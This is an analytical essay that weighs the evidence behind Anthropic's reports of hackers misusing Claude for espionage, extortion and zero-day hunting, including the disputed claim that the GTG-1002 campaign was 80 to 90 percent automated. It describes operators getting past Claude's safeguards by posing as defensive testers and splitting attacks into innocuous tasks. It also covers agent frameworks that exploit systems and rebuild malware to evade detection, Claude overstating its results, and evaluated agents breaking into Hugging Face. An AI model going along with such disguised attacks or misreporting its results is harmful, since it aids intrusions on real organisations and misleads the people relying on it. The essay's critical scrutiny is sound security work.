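Anthropic describes the Vietnam case in one page. For nine months, a Chinese-speaking hacker used Claude while attacking critical infrastructure in Vietnam. Claude wrote tools to scan Vietnamese internet addresses, improved the hacker's methods for obtaining passwords, helped exploit flaws in Linux and websites, and planned how to move from one machine to the next. By Anthropic's count, Claude helped with 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

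Even so, Anthropic called Claude an assistant in this campaign and listed its roles as adviser, programmer, analyst and consultant. The hacker was already an expert in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases. Anthropic wrote that Claude "enhanced" the operation but did not say by how much. Claude most likely helped mainly by making the hacker faster, and somewhat by widening the range of systems they could attack, because a hacker who knows Linux well can still use help with an unfamiliar web application. Google described similar use of Gemini by Chinese groups as help with productivity.

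It is also unclear what the hacker achieved. According to the full report, the hacker "appears to have compromised" major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic's accompanying announcement mentions only "an attempt to compromise Vietnamese telecommunications infrastructure". The Japan Times (2025) reported without qualification that the hacker had used Claude to compromise a major provider. The attribution to China rests on the hacker's language, methods and choice of targets, which Anthropic found consistent with Chinese state groups, but Anthropic did not link the hacker to a named group.

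### What other people could check

Anthropic's best evidence is the material that passed through Claude. Claude wrote the malware and the ransom notes, so Anthropic could read them. Claude also sorted thousands of patient files and bank details, which the hacker would have needed to get from somewhere else if the victims were invented. GTG-2002 therefore very likely broke into some organisations and prepared to extort money from them.

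The logs are less reliable where Claude reported its own success. In the November case, Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. The August report includes a reconstructed summary in which Claude lists its achievements against a government financial institution, including full administrative control. Anthropic did not explain how it counted the 17 break-ins, and if it relied on summaries like that one, the true number could be lower.

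Other claims go beyond the logs. Anthropic wrote that its cases "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour across all frontier AI models", meaning the most advanced models of every developer, but it could see only how its own models were used.

Outsiders had very little evidence for checking Anthropic's account. Sriram noted that Anthropic had published no technical indicators such as internet addresses or prompts. This is true of GTG-2002, but for the ransomware seller the report gives the address of a hidden website, a contact email and the names of the forums, so other researchers could find the adverts. The adverts show that someone was selling ransomware, but not that Claude wrote it. The report gives no file signatures for the malware on VirusTotal, so nobody could look up the samples there.

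Anthropic did not name any of the 17 organisations. No outside security firm put its name to the findings, whereas Microsoft had done so for OpenAI's first report. Anthropic said it had shared indicators with partners and authorities. Some of them may have confirmed parts of its account privately, but the report includes no such confirmation.

The prompts, summaries and ransom notes that Anthropic published to illustrate the GTG-2002 case are all simulated. Anthropic said its staff wrote them after analysing files from the real operation. There are good reasons not to print a real ransom note, which could identify the victim and teach other criminals, but readers have therefore never seen what Claude actually wrote.

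Anthropic also seems to have put the report together in a hurry. In the fraud chapter, the account of a service that sells false identities repeats the account of a stolen-card shop word for word, including the tactics, the impact and the description of the criminal. The mistake doesn't concern GTG-2002, but readers who can't check the report have to rely on Anthropic's care in preparing it.

The early reaction was mixed. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, quoted Anthropic's account at length and accepted it. The sharpest criticism came in November, when Creative Collaboration's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article, used Anthropic's ransomware case as a typical example of the exaggerated stories that AI companies tell while looking for investors. But the article's evidence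 was Google's analysis of five other pieces of malware, and their failure doesn't show that GTG-5004's ransomware failed too. A company with a motive to exaggerate may still be telling the truth.

BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes the security expert Kevin Beaumont, who thought the November report was odd and added, "Their prior one was, too." In that post, Beaumont gave no specific reason for doubting the August report. The complaint that the November report lacked indicators applies equally to the August account of GTG-2002. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information about the November attacks and got no answer. In the August report, Anthropic stated that it had shared indicators with partners, which gives those partners some help but leaves sceptics with nothing to examine.

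## The espionage campaign that Anthropic said was 80 to 90 percent automated

In mid-September 2025, the month after it published the extortion case, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code. Its staff investigated for the next ten days, banning accounts as they found them and notifying affected organisations. They called the group responsible GTG-1002 and judged "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. In November Anthropic reported that the group had tried to break into roughly 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

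Anthropic believed that this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "without substantial human intervention", and it estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein said that hackers were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations in March 2025, and that after Claude Code came out they used it to write scripts faster. He called the September operation "the most autonomous misuse we've seen".

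If Anthropic's account is right, the campaign shows that a 2025 model could do much more for skilled hackers than the surveys of chat users recorded. Many security researchers doubted the account, and others accepted it but thought the campaign mattered less than Anthropic claimed.

### Who did what

GTG-1002 built a software framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying out a password, and handed them to separate instances of Claude. These instances used hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. The framework also tracked each attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and collected the results. The operators got past Claude's safety training by posing as a security firm running defensive tests and by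 giving Claude tasks that looked harmless on their own.

Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and set up the cover story |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once, in some cases listing hundreds of services | Gave the first instruction |
| 3. Finding weaknesses | Looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and checked that it worked | Decided whether to go ahead with the break-in |
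| 4. Moving through the network | Collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems | Reviewed the passwords and approved access to the most sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Keeping records | Wrote up the whole attack as it went along | Nothing that Anthropic mentions |

The records let operators stop an attack and resume it later, or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams, which would continue spying after the first operation ended.

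Anthropic described two pieces of work in more detail. In one, Claude scanned a target, found a well-known type of flaw in a server, researched how to exploit it, and wrote and tested the code. A person read Claude's report and approved the attack, and Claude carried it out. In the other, Claude logged in to a database with stolen passwords, identified the accounts with the most access, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the data and wrote a summary. A person then reviewed the summary and approved what to take, but Claude had already downloaded the data, so the person seems to have been deciding what to keep more than whether to steal it.

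According to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the operators gave short commands like "yes, continue" and "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?"

The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that professional security testers use, including network scanners and password crackers, and wrote its own code mostly to connect them to Claude. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Anthropic did not name any of these programs.

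According to Anthropic's full report, Claude frequently exaggerated, reported passwords that did not work, and occasionally invented data or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic's shorter post for general readers mentions only occasional errors. Neither document gives a count of the errors.

*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* goes further and suggests that Claude may have hallucinated the stolen information itself. This is unlikely to be true of all the information. Anthropic found that far more data went into Claude than text came out, and took this as a sign that Claude was reading stolen files. Claude could not have invented data that a tool fetched from somebody else's server, though it could have exaggerated how valuable the data was. Anthropic also wrote that its investigation had "validated" the handful of successful intrusions, but it did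 not explain how.

### What the 80 to 90 percent counts

Anthropic has described what the 80 to 90 percent figure measures in several ways. According to the full report, Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of "tactical" work, and people contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". According to the shorter post, Claude performed 80 to 90 percent of the campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, estimated before Congress in December 2025 that the group had automated 80 to 90 percent of "the work that previously required humans to do" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

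These are different quantities. Tactical work means running the attack, which excludes the planning and preparation that "the campaign" would normally include. Graham's version compares the campaign with an earlier kind that people would have run by hand. Anthropic wrote that it had looked at the operation's pace, number of requests and patterns of activity, but it did not publish a calculation.

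Anthropic gave times for the two detailed examples, which allows a rough check. In the first, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. The human share of the total time is between 0.8 percent (2 minutes out of 242, if the person took the least time and Claude the most) and 14.3 percent (10 minutes out of 70, if the person took the most time and Claude the least). In the second, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes, so the human share is between 1.4 percent (5 minutes out of 365) and 14.3 percent (20 minutes out of 140).

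People therefore accounted for roughly 1 to 14 percent of the time in both examples, and Claude for the rest. Both extremes are unlikely, since a longer job probably takes longer to review. If short reviews went with short jobs and long reviews with long ones, the human share was only 3 to 5 percent. To reach the 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic gave for the campaign, a person would have had to spend about 7 to 15 minutes on every hour of Claude's work. So Anthropic's headline figure for automation is lower than its examples imply. Either people did more in the parts of the campaign that the examples don't cover, or Anthropic picked examples in which Claude needed little help.

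A share of time is hard to interpret, though, because an agent may spend much of an hour waiting for a scan to finish, while a person may decide in two minutes whether a break-in goes ahead. Other measures of the same campaign would give very different results. If actions were counted, five human decisions against 2,000 requests to the model would put the human share at about 0.25 percent. Counting only the most important decisions would instead make people central, because they authorised the break-ins, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data.

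Labour saved is probably the most useful measure because it comes closest to uplift. Klein told CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten people. The group saved 90 percent of the labour if one operator did the work of ten, or 80 percent if two did. This range matches Graham's version of the figure, although Anthropic has not said that it calculated the figure this way. The calculation also depends on Klein's guess at the size of a hypothetical team.

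None of these measures includes the work of building the framework. "The hardest part of this entire system was building this framework," Klein said, calling it "human intensive". CyberScoop noted that people also had to connect Claude to the hacking tools, which takes programming skill and planning. Graham told Congress that the group had invested significant resources and used a sophisticated network to get around Anthropic's safeguards and detection.

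The human share of the work can depend heavily on whether it includes time spent building the framework. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Claude worked for ten hours on each of 30 targets and people spent half an hour on each. People would have done 15 of the 315 hours, or about 5 percent. If one programmer had also spent four weeks (160 hours) building the framework, the human share would be 175 of 475 hours, or about 37 percent. If the group used the same framework on 300 targets instead of 30, the share would fall to 310 of 3,310 hours, or about 9 percent.

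The work of building the framework therefore counts heavily against the claim of autonomy in a first campaign and much less in later ones. It also matters less if attackers can download a framework instead of writing one. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* mentions Hexstrike, a package already available in 2025 that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, but adds that such software still needs a lot of human work and expertise. By September 2026, Anthropic wrote that public frameworks such as PentAGI gave anyone who downloaded them much of the scaffolding.

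The framework also raises the question of how much the model itself contributed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, concluded in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* that Claude Code could not have run such an operation by itself. AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* describes tests that support this. Language models that used a toolkit called Incalmo fully compromised 5 of 10 practice networks and partly compromised 4 more, one of them modelled on the breach of the credit agency Equifax. Without the toolkit, they failed almost completely. The result with the toolkit is the relevant one for a company that wants to know what its model could do for a determined attacker, but GTG-1002 does not show what an ordinary user of Claude Code could have done in 2025.

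The count of human minutes may also be too low. Anthropic wrote that Claude's errors required careful validation of "all claimed results". A person could hardly validate up to six hours of an agent's work in five to twenty minutes. Perhaps the operators checked only the claims they cared about and left Claude to find out which passwords failed, or they checked the results later, where Anthropic could not see them do it. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram at which a person checks Claude's output or sends Claude back to do more work. The teams that took over the access afterwards would have added human hours that the log doesn't include.

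Readers have sometimes understated the human role Anthropic described. Anthropic's post said that people stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", but its full report used "campaign" for both the attack on a single target and the whole operation. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, describes people as involved at only four to six decision points in an operation against about thirty targets. If the number is per target and every attack had run its full course, the total would be 120 to 180. Most of the attacks failed, so the real total was probably lower, but still probably much higher than six.

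### The speed of the attack

Anthropic originally wrote in its post that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. On 14 November, a day after publication, it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". At a thousand requests per second, Claude would make 3.6 million in an hour, compared with about 11,000 at three per second. The full report gives the lower rate, so the original wording was probably a mistake made in summarising it.

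Anthropic wrote that the pace of the requests "proves" that the attackers were using an autonomous model and not chatting with it. The corrected rate still supports some of this, since nobody can type several commands a second and paste the results back. It is also plausible for an agent, because three requests a second spread over 30 targets is one request per target every ten seconds. But the rate shows only that software was sending the requests, which a simple script can also do. It doesn't show how many of the choices Claude made and how many the attackers had already built into their framework. Anthropic's descriptions of Claude finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it are better evidence of that, but outsiders have seen none of the logs behind them.

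A mistake this large in the most widely read version of the report made Anthropic look careless and made the attack sound much stranger than it was. The company did disclose the correction at the bottom of the post.

### Doubts about the events

Some critics doubted that Claude had done what Anthropic described, or said nobody could tell whether it had. Others doubted that the hackers worked for China. A third group, probably the largest among the security professionals reporters quoted, accepted that something like this had happened but disputed how new or important it was.

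The report's lack of indicators of compromise mostly casts doubt on its account of the events. An offensive security specialist who goes by djnn wrote, in a post quoted by The Stack, that the report "smells like bullshit". djnn said that threat reports normally include such indicators, along with dates and the names of the attackers' tools, and that very little in this one was verifiable. Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on.

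Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to release them publicly. He did not explain why. Hospitals and small companies without such agreements gained nothing. None of the recipients seems to have publicly vouched for the indicators.

Public indicators would have helped outsiders confirm that the break-ins took place, but only Anthropic's logs could show directly that Claude carried them out. Investigators without logs have to infer it. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published in October 2025 on another group with suspected links to China. Volexity included technical indicators, and it concluded from the pace and variety of the group's campaigns, and from some nonsensical decisions, that the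 group used language models. It cautioned that no single clue would be conclusive. Volexity's readers could check the attacks and had to trust only its reasoning about AI, whereas Anthropic's readers had to take both on trust. Anthropic did publish indicators in its September 2026 report (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could make AI models "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He asked why the models gave the attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time when everyone else had to put up with flattery, stonewalling and "acid trips".

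Tentler seems to have misread the 80 to 90 percent figure, which is Claude's share of the work. Anthropic never said how often Claude did what the attackers asked, but it did say that Claude often exaggerated and sometimes made things up, which is what Tentler complained about. A framework that sends thousands of requests can also tolerate many bad answers, as long as somebody or something notices them. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao, a data science lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, said that parts of the story were probably overstated but that some details "ring true". Ajao's examples were that the attackers split the attack into small tasks, that made-up findings had to be corrected, and that only a minority of the targets were breached.

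Besides the Incalmo tests, there was other evidence that models could do this kind of work with good scaffolding. CyberScoop mentions New York University researchers who used a public version of ChatGPT in 2025 to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, and the startup XBOW, whose AI tool topped the rankings of people who report software flaws for rewards. None of these projects attacked a well-defended organisation without its consent. As IAPS pointed out, researchers had shown multi-stage attacks only in practice environments, and evaluations of leading models had found limited ability to attack autonomously. Tentler's scepticism was reasonable given what was public at the time, but his argument doesn't show that the campaign was impossible.

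The report contains almost no evidence for the link to China. Klein later told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched what the Chinese Ministry of State Security would probably want. He said the operators also worked from about nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, but that he could not disclose everything. According to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking. The Express Tribune reported that several analysts wanted the technical evidence before accepting the attribution.

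Overlapping infrastructure is the strongest of these clues, but also the hardest for outsiders to examine. A private contractor could keep the same office hours and holidays as a spy agency, and a careful impostor could copy them. Anthropic's wording has also varied. It called the group "Chinese state-sponsored" without qualification in the full report, expressed "high confidence" in that judgement in the shorter post, and referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" in September 2026. Anthropic did not say that it had changed its mind, so it may just have chosen a more cautious word in a later summary.

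A wrong attribution would not change the evidence about Claude's capability, because Claude did the same things whoever directed it. It would slightly change the evidence about uplift. A state agency could have hired ten hackers, so Claude mainly saved it money and time, but a small private group might not have been able to attack 30 organisations without Claude.

The security researcher known as the Grugq, in a comment quoted by The Stack, agreed with the blogger at mbgsec that it was odd for Chinese spies to use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected a Chinese state group to build something in-house, since American companies are more likely to catch misuse of their models. She concluded that the hackers "did want to be seen" and suggested that Beijing may have been sending Washington a message about what its hackers could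 do.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered this point directly, but Graham's testimony that the group tried to avoid detection by Anthropic counts against Saade's theory, because a group that wanted publicity would have had little reason to do so. The choice of an American model was not unusual either, since Google and OpenAI had repeatedly found Chinese hackers using Gemini and ChatGPT. Chinese hackers may have preferred Claude Code because it was good at programming. Saade questioned the group's identity and motives but did not dispute that the attacks had happened.

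The accusation of a hidden motive came from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. When US senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for AI regulation, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that a company gets rules written to suit itself. According to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Warns of AI-Driven Hacking Campaign Linked to China* (2025), Meta had released its AI systems openly, and LeCun believed that Anthropic was using "dubious studies" to scare people into regulating such models. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* noted that LeCun was reportedly about to leave Meta. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report "a marketing stunt" in a post that heise quoted.

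Anthropic had interests at stake. It ended the report by arguing that the abilities that help attackers also make Claude crucial for defence, and it advised security teams to experiment with AI. But the report was also embarrassing, because a company that markets itself on safety had to admit that hackers had talked its model into attacking other companies and governments, and that some of the attacks had worked. LeCun had his own interest in keeping open models free of regulation, and he did not point to anything false in the report.

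The Stack gave a more specific reason for suspicion. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed in a post that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan examined the example and found that Opus had apparently made up both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that the post had been written for a broad audience. The episode is a good reason to be wary of Anthropic's claims about Claude's abilities. It gives less reason to doubt that hackers attacked particular organisations, since Anthropic told those organisations and the authorities, who could have contradicted it. Graham also repeated the main claims to Congress under oath.

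### Doubts about the significance

Beaumont also complained that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", and so he saw nothing new for defenders to learn. Anthropic agreed that the tools were common, but argued that attackers could now become more capable by combining them, and that the method would spread quickly because it didn't require inventing anything.

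Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, took a middle position in TechRadar. He said the attackers used existing tools but had an AI agent replace their usual human operator, so defenders faced nothing new but had much less time to notice and respond. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were "trivial and not scary" and that the orchestration was the frightening part. He compared the campaign to the first simple program a beginner writes to show that a computer works.

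Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90 percent figure hard to accept. She described the operation as a hybrid of AI and human direction, and argued that hackers could get similar efficiency from existing frameworks and scripts. Ajao also noted that state-backed groups had automated parts of their work for years.

Whether she is right depends on what the AI did that a script could not. A script follows steps its author foresaw. In Anthropic's first example, Claude chose its next step after seeing what the scan had found, and wrote code for that particular flaw. An ordinary scanner doesn't do this, although other programs can exploit flaws already in their libraries. Anthropic did not say whether the flaw was already public, how closely Claude's code followed published examples, or whether a standard tool would have got in just as easily.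 Without those details, it's impossible to tell how much of the 80 to 90 percent hackers could have automated years before.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that nobody outside Anthropic knew "which tasks were truly accelerated by AI", though she gave the company credit for publishing. She also asked where the model had hallucinated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the results were. She wanted examples of prompts, code and failures so that defenders could learn from them.

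Anthropic has answered only parts of this. The four to six decision points give some idea of how often people were supposed to intervene, and Klein's team of ten gives a rough idea of the labour saved. Anthropic has not published an error rate. Without helping any attacker, it could have reported how many of the 30 targets reached each phase, how many of Claude's claimed break-ins were real, and how many hours the operators spent logged in. These numbers would be better evidence of Claude's ability than the 80 to 90 percent figure, which doesn't measure how well Claude did the work.

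*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* argues that the campaign's low success rate undermines the claim that agents are newly dangerous. If "a handful" means three to five, the group got into 10 to 17 percent of its targets. (CyberScoop's opening sentence wrongly reported that hackers breached at least 30 organisations.) It's not clear what a good rate would be, because Anthropic did not compare the campaign with one run by people against similar targets. Some attacks may have ended early because Anthropic banned the accounts. A low rate also matters less to an attacker who can try many targets with little labour, as automation would allow.

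Anthropic's claim about who benefits goes furthest beyond the evidence. It concluded that the campaign "demonstrates" much lower barriers to sophisticated attacks, and that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks of this kind. But it described GTG-1002 as well-resourced and professional, and the framework as hard to build. The campaign shows what skilled people could do with Claude once they had done the difficult programming. Anthropic was predicting that a novice could do the same, and it needed other cases to support that prediction. Live Science nevertheless concluded that most of its experts cared little whether Claude had done 50 or 90 percent of the work, since even partial automation would make espionage cheaper and easier to expand.

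### What has come out since

By December 2026, no named victim, government or outside security firm seems to have publicly confirmed the campaign, and nobody seems to have disproved it. Many later publications mention it, but they rely on the same source, so they don't independently confirm it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, calls the campaign "a qualitative change". It cites Anthropic's post, a law firm's memo about that post, and the IAPS analysis, which is also based on Anthropic's account. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) states that GTG-1002 "settled a question that had been theoretical until then", and its evidence is also Anthropic's report.

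MITRE ATT&CK's entry for the campaign helps defenders compare its techniques with those of other groups, but it summarises published accounts and adds no new evidence. Its opening describes Claude Code as performing everything from reconnaissance to data theft "at approximately 30 entities", although Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. MITRE was more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible, calling GTG-1002 a "likely China nexus" actor.

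Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the operating model it had seen in 2025 had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. This makes the 2025 account more believable, since many attackers would be unlikely to adopt a method that never worked. It also somewhat supports the prediction about less experienced groups. But the 2026 claim is still Anthropic's interpretation of its own logs.

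A later accident is better evidence that AI agents can carry out an attack largely on their own. *BlueSTAR* describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its live systems. The agents were models under evaluation, and they took thousands of separate actions at machine speed. Days later Anthropic reported three more incidents of the same kind. Critics had argued in 2025 that agents could not chain the steps of an attack together without people, and by the summer of 2026 that was plainly no longer true. Hugging Face described the attack as its victim, whereas the GTG-1002 report includes no victim's account. But the break-in came ten months after the Chinese campaign, and models improved quickly in that time, so it can't show how much Claude did alone in September 2025.

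## Anthropic's 2026 cases

Anthropic's main evidence that attackers of every kind had adopted this way of working is a set of hacking cases it published on 10 September 2026, in a report of more than 140 pages that also covers propaganda, surveillance, weapons and fraud. The 37 pages on hacking describe operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Anthropic wrote at the start of the hacking chapter that the report "attempts to measure uplift" in speed, scale and depth, but didn't define these terms. In the cases, speed is mostly the time between the first stolen login and the theft of data, and scale is the number of victims one operator handles. Depth seems to mean how far attackers get into systems they don't already know. Anthropic also argued that commentators focus on AI writing exploits, but that the greater risk comes from AI's help at every stage of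 an attack.

### GTG-20006: Russian espionage

GTG-20006, which Anthropic cautiously connects to Midnight Blizzard, mostly targeted Ukraine's government, military and diplomats, along with companies that make drones and drone parts. It also targeted embassies, think tanks and a Southeast Asian shipping agency. The group sent phishing emails, took over WhatsApp accounts and broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It used the hotel networks to send guests to fake pages designed to trick them into installing malware.

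The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, which revealed the suppliers and an unannounced product. From a North African government technology authority, it took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. It also stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

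CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes the campaign as having "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's count of more than 20 includes organisations the group had only scanned or planned to attack. The break-ins Anthropic described affected at least 11 to 15 organisations, depending on how many victims appear in more than one of its lists.

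The group's agents registered web addresses, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for people who fell for them. Claude also ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Other agents checked whether security products had started to detect the group's malware. If so, they modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected, then prepared it for use against new victims.

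Anthropic wrote that during the phishing, the operator stepped in mainly to refine the instruction files that guided Claude. Later in the report, however, it used GTG-20006 as its example of an operation in which a person made every individual targeting decision. Both may be true, since the phishing could have run with little supervision while someone directed the break-ins closely.

Anthropic drew its boldest conclusion from the rebuilding of malware by AI agents. When defenders learn to recognise a malicious program, its makers normally have to spend time and money changing it. Having agents make the changes costs attackers much less, and Anthropic wrote that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders". But it also wrote that attackers could now outpace defenders "at least in theory". It did not publish how often the agents rebuilt the malware, how long a rebuild took, or how often the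 new version got past a real victim's defences. The case therefore shows that a state group built such a system, but not that the system outpaced defenders.

This case also has the best outside evidence. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), published in July, describes the same hotel Wi-Fi campaign, and Anthropic cited it. Some details match closely. Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes a program called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware disguised as a "Cloud Sync Service". Both companies described malware that stops a computer's antivirus software from updating. Microsoft published file signatures and internet addresses that others could check.

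Microsoft's evidence about the hackers' use of AI is much weaker. It wrote that they used AI to support "a significant portion" of their operations, but did not say which model they used or how it knew. Microsoft thought that AI might have helped write one script because its comments were unusually thorough. Some of them explained how the code avoided Microsoft's own detection rules. Microsoft also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so some of its information about AI may have come from them. Its findings are strong evidence that the attacks happened, but weak independent evidence of what Claude did in them.

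Investigators disagree about which Russian agency was responsible. According to CPO Magazine and *MFA Bypassing*, the security firm ReliaQuest linked a similar hotel campaign to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. Microsoft attributes the activity to part of Midnight Blizzard, which works for Russia's foreign intelligence service, and believes the two groups use similar methods but operate independently. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

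### GTG-50014: affiliates of ShinyHunters

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data from companies and demands money not to publish it. Anthropic suspected that several clusters of Claude users were affiliates. The clusters had their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they were part of one operation.

The affiliates mostly took whatever access they could find. One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and API keys (secret codes that let software use an online service) that developers had left inside. Most of the affiliate's confirmed break-ins used logins from this search or a similar one aimed at programmers' accounts.

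Once inside a system, an operator typically gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving data with a stolen login. Claude examined the system, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and continued until it had finished. Anthropic wrote that people in its cases still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to make money from them.

The affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company into paying. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic did not say that they copied the records. The operators also claimed they could remotely control an energy company's electric car chargers in customers' homes, but Anthropic presented this only as their claim.

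Several of the victims were software providers that held data for other companies. One affiliate broke into such a provider and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers. Over about 34 hours, the affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies. Anthropic wrote that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work".

These are large numbers, but they are weak evidence of Claude's ability. If one database holds the login tokens, copying 2,100 of them may take little more effort than copying 20. It would be more useful to know how hard the database was to reach and whether Claude found the way there without help. The most informative figure is probably from another break-in, in which the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. This requires finding out what the token gives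 access to and working through several layers of permissions, and an agent that can quickly read unfamiliar systems should help most with those tasks.

The criminals also stole API keys for Claude from Anthropic's customers. One attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity seemed to come from the victim.

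### GTG-10007: a search for unknown flaws

GTG-10007 is a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering. Anthropic called the case a sustained espionage operation but did not say that the Chinese state had ordered it.

The group targeted about 50 organisations, and Anthropic described successful attacks on three. It took student data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. In attacks on internal networks, a lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. Thirteen more agents ran on a schedule and collected public material, including documents from American military websites. They saved targets, passwords and instructions between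 sessions, so the work could resume where it had stopped.

People developed the tools, read the output and took part directly in some of the break-ins. Anthropic wrote that they concentrated this hands-on work "exclusively" on victims inside China. Either the agents took the Southeast Asian records with little human involvement or Anthropic's description is slightly inconsistent, and Anthropic did not explain which.

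The group's most unusual project was an automated search for zero-days. Agents translated the software inside security and network devices back into readable code and looked for weaknesses. When they suspected one, they wrote code to exploit it, tried the code on a copy of the product in a lab, and revised it until it worked. The agents continued the research while people were away.

Anthropic reported three results from this work. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product designed to detect intruders, and confirmed them in its own lab. It also produced working exploits for several families of network and security devices. One workflow yielded "more than a dozen possible zero day findings in a single month".

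The last figure is the easiest to quote and the weakest evidence. A possible finding may turn out to be a harmless bug, an already reported flaw or a mistake by the model. If half of the 14 findings were false and two more were already known, the group would have five zero-days. CyberScoop kept the qualification, calling them "potential" zero-days. The confirmed flaws in the security product are better evidence, but it was the hackers who confirmed them. Anthropic did not name the product or say whether its maker had verified or fixed anything. It reported that the group had tried to exploit the same kinds of network device at several government organisations, but not that any attempt worked.

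Anthropic also published no indicators of compromise for this group, although it did for GTG-20006, the ShinyHunters affiliates and GTG-50029. Outsiders therefore have the least to check in this case, which includes the most striking claim about Claude's technical ability.

### GTG-50029: a lone political hacker

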